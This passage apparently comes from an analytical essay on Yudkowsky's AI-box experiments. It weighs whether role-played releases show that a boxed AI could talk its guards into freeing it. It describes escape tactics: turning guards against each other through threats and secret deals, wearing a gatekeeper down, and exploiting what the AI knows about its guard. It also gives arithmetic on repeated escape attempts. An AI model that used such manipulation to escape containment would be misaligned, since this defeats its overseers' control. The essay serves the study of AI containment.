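Other readers doubted that more guards would help. One compared adding guards to raising a five-inch fence by half an inch, since they would all have the same kind of brain. Another suggested that the AI could turn the guards against each other by threatening to punish all of them except the one who set it free. Each guard would worry that a colleague might release it first. The AI might carry out threats from inside the box by making a deal with one guard against another.

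These are reasonable fears about a powerful enough AI, but the releases are not evidence for them, because Yudkowsky never played against a committee. He did suggest a variant in which the AI could talk secretly with any member of a committee. Each member would be physically able to free it, though only the whole committee would have the right to, and members could report their secret conversations truthfully or falsely. A series of such games would be much better evidence about the threat of an AI dividing its guards.

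The commenter who is presumably Shulman still supported boxing after his own defeat. He reasoned that Yudkowsky therefore had no argument against it that convinced everyone. In a related discussion, he wrote that such limits would work better on modestly superintelligent systems, but that they seemed to take few resources and might help with a wider range. Almost everyone he had talked to about it at Yudkowsky's institute and at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute agreed. These people took dangerous AI very seriously, and they evidently did not think the releases had refuted boxing.

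### Causes that would also be present with a real AI

Even an honest release may be irrelevant to real AI. It is informative if its cause would also act on a real AI's guard, but not if that cause depends on two humans playing a game.

Outside payments and threats clearly fail this test. The demonstration appeal also fails, because it works only if the AI is role-played and releasing it is safe. A real AI might tell its guard that a small, controlled escape would usefully warn the world, but the guard would have to believe that the escape would stay small.

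The duty to pay attention is harder to classify. One critic considered it among the biggest flaws in the game, because the AI player could abuse the gatekeeper until he was desperate to leave, or give him arguments that he would need time or outside help to analyse. The critic argued that neither tactic would help a real AI, because a real guard could walk away or consult someone. That is true in a well-run laboratory, so any release that came from exhaustion is weaker evidence about real AI. But the duty does not explain McFadzean's release, since he stayed long after he was free to leave. A real guard who walked away would also have to come back to work the next day, and the AI could resume where it had stopped.

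Some AI players, such as Ra, knew their opponents well. A reader of Tuxedage's account pointed out that a boxed AI could not research its guard, because it would have only the information its captors chose to give it. The reader also doubted that all human minds share the same weak points. These are good reasons to discount games between friends. They apply less to an AI trained on much of the public internet, because it may have read a good deal of what its guard has written.

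Real guards may also be harder to surprise than the gatekeepers were. One critic of the secrecy rule observed that a laboratory would probably train its guards with practice games and let them read the transcripts. When Garret hinted at an approach that would stop working once people knew it, another reader replied that if an AI could escape that way, every AI researcher needed to hear about it. Someone else worried that hearing about it would make researchers overestimate their protection against tricks nobody had thought of yet. Both points seem right, since training would make a release by a known trick less likely, but a far more capable AI would presumably have tricks that the training didn't cover.

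If Yudkowsky won because his opponents already accepted that a friendly AI would be enormously valuable, the releases are some evidence of how AI researchers would act, but little evidence of how prison guards or the general public would. By default, the protocol assumes that the gatekeeper's character is intimately familiar with the AI project and knows at least as much about the Singularity as the person playing him. That fairly describes the people who would probably talk to a real boxed AI. A laboratory could give the decision to people with other backgrounds, though they might be worse at noticing when the AI's technical claims were false.

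Gatekeepers of a real AI might also be weakly committed to keeping it confined. Many people would take a job with a powerful AI because they were curious about it, and some would hope for a good reason to release it. But they would not know, as Shulman did, that nothing bad could happen.

### What real stakes would change

After reading that Yudkowsky had won games played for small sums and lost games played for large ones, one commenter concluded that his persuasion mostly stops working once people feel a bit of real fear. Another replied that a real boxed AI would be "possibly the ultimate high stakes gamble", because the guard would probably want to let it out if it was friendly. The guard would have more to fear than in a role-play, but also much more to gain, the commenter argued. The commenter who appears to be Shulman made the same point when someone asked whether the low stakes made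 the game unrealistic. He agreed that they did, but said the incentives to release a real AI would also be real.

Let *p* be the probability that the AI is safe, *B* the benefit of releasing a safe AI and *L* the loss from releasing a dangerous one. A guard who cares only about consequences should release the AI if *pB* is greater than (1 − *p*)*L*, that is, if *p* is greater than *L*/(*L* + *B*). If the loss is a hundred times the benefit, he needs to be more than 99% sure that the AI is safe. If they are equal, anything over 50% is enough.

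Making both stakes a thousand times larger doesn't change this threshold, because such a guard cares about the size of the loss relative to the benefit. Yudkowsky's later games raised only the loss from a release. A gatekeeper who gave in would owe thousands of dollars, but he would receive no cure for cancer if the AI turned out to be friendly. The two refusals are therefore poor evidence that a guard would resist when both the loss and the benefit are real.

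The formula compares only expected consequences. Fear could also make a real guard examine the AI's claims more carefully, and most people would hesitate to risk everyone's lives on their own estimate of *p*. Real danger would probably make some difference, but the games cannot show how much.

### Whether the demonstration appeal still shows something

A defender can reply, as christopherj did, that the gatekeeper was still persuaded of something, even if the demonstration appeal would be useless to a real AI.

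The release is an effective reply to anyone who claims that no one could ever persuade them to let the AI out. The gatekeeper had resolved to keep it in, but he let it out after some conversation. He evidently had not foreseen every argument that might move him, and there is no reason to think he had missed only one.

The reply does not defend the claim that a human can persuade a resolute guard. A gatekeeper who loses a game on purpose to warn the world has not neglected any duty that a real guard would have. If he believes that guards are easy to manipulate, he may well be more careful with a real AI than before. The concern that led him to release the role-played AI would then also make him keep a real one in.

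Defending his own account of the appeal, Miles argued that if Yudkowsky could have used it to win unfairly, this was evidence that AIs cannot be boxed, because the appeal is more likely to work if they cannot be. It depends on convincing the gatekeeper that an AI would always get out, and people are presumably somewhat easier to convince of true things than of false ones.

Miles's reasoning has the right form, but it supports only a small change in belief. Suppose gatekeepers would accept the appeal 30% of the time if powerful AIs could talk their way out, and 20% of the time if they could not. The likelihood ratio is 1.5, which would move someone from 50% to 60% confidence that powerful AIs could do so. The change should be smaller for a reader who has already weighed the arguments about boxing. Learning that Russell found them convincing should affect him only as far as he trusts Russell's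 judgement.

### A 1% chance of persuasion

Some readers think it hardly matters how often gatekeepers give in, so long as they sometimes do. One commenter argued that any chance of an AI talking itself out is catastrophic, because an attacker needs to find only one weakness. On this view, if an AI has a 1% chance of persuading somebody to disable the other safeguards, no safeguard can make the whole system more than 99% secure.

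The commenter, presumably Shulman, replied that other measures can reduce the risk by making the AI less likely to try to escape. A prisoner with a 1% chance of escaping, who faces execution if he fails, might not try. Developers might design an AI that avoids such gambles when it expects punishment for failure or a reward for staying put.

The first commenter answered that this only changes the problem, and that the new risk will be a floor too. Prisoners attempt nearly hopeless escapes if their lives are bad enough. The commenter had just read about somebody who escaped from a North Korean prison camp, where an attempt is punishable by death, and thought the chance of reaching South Korea alive might have been about 1%. Even a prisoner who dislikes risk might try this, because it may be his best option. The reply was that one should try "to make the 99% option fairly good".

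The risk from persuasion is the chance that the AI tries it multiplied by the chance that it succeeds if it does. If the AI tries in only one case out of ten, a 1% chance of success becomes a 0.1% risk. The risk is still above zero, as the first commenter insisted, but that is not a strong argument against safeguards that can make it ten times smaller.

Repeated attempts, however, make release more likely. An AI with an independent 1% chance of getting out on each attempt would have about a 63% chance of getting out within a hundred attempts. A laboratory would therefore greatly reduce the risk by noticing the first attempt and ending the conversations.

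The floor also holds only if one persuaded person can disable everything else. If two people had to agree, and the AI had an independent 1% chance of persuading each, the risk would fall to 1 in 10,000. An argument that persuades one guard may also persuade the other, so the chances would not be fully independent, and the risk would lie between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100.

Yudkowsky's games add little to this dispute. An honest release makes it hard to claim that the chance of success is zero, and the first commenter's argument requires nothing more. But the AI player in those games had agreed to try, risked at most a small sum in the early ones, and faced no punishment afterwards, so the results don't show how often an AI would try to get out.

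### Anecdotes and harsher verdicts

Yudkowsky called the results strictly anecdotal and left readers to decide, according to their own philosophy of science, whether anecdotal evidence is better than none. By the likelihood-ratio test, it is better than none unless the ratio is exactly one, though it may be only slightly better.

One defender thought the releases were materially better evidence than an ordinary anecdote, because people knew about the experiment before they knew its results. Advance notice helps because it prevents a player from announcing only his wins, but the defence is weaker for the three later games, which never appeared on Yudkowsky's page.

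One critic called the experiment "complete junk science" because it was a role-playing game with no recording, verification or witnesses. The critic thought that people should change their views about as much as they would after watching Derren Brown, a British stage performer known for apparent feats of mind control. Brown has some of the skills he claims, the critic said, but it is hard to reassure a television audience that he isn't using stooges. The experiment's defender agreed that the comparison was apt. It still leaves the experiment some value as evidence, because a viewer who is unsure about the stooges can learn a little about what a skilled performer can do.

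In *About the AI-Box experiment*, a user called Clippy dismissed the experiment as "a ridiculous waste of time that proves nothing". This was probably at least half a joke, because Clippy was a novelty account that posted as an AI devoted to making paperclips, and such an AI would want to discourage research on containment.

A more serious reason to dismiss the releases is that Yudkowsky beat followers and lost to outsiders, so his record would measure only how well his ideas appeal to believers. This doesn't fit the facts very well, since Wallace, who did not give in, apparently belonged to the same circle as the gatekeepers who did.

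Another LessWrong reader accused a critic of praising empirical evidence but rejecting some of the only data available on theoretical grounds, without offering anything better. The complaint was fair against anyone who gave the releases no weight. In 2015, two friends met part of the critics' objection by publishing the log of their game, so readers can see how that gatekeeper came to give in. The log allows a much lower value of *a* than Yudkowsky's secret games do, although a friend with no money at stake is not much like the resolute guard in the original claim.
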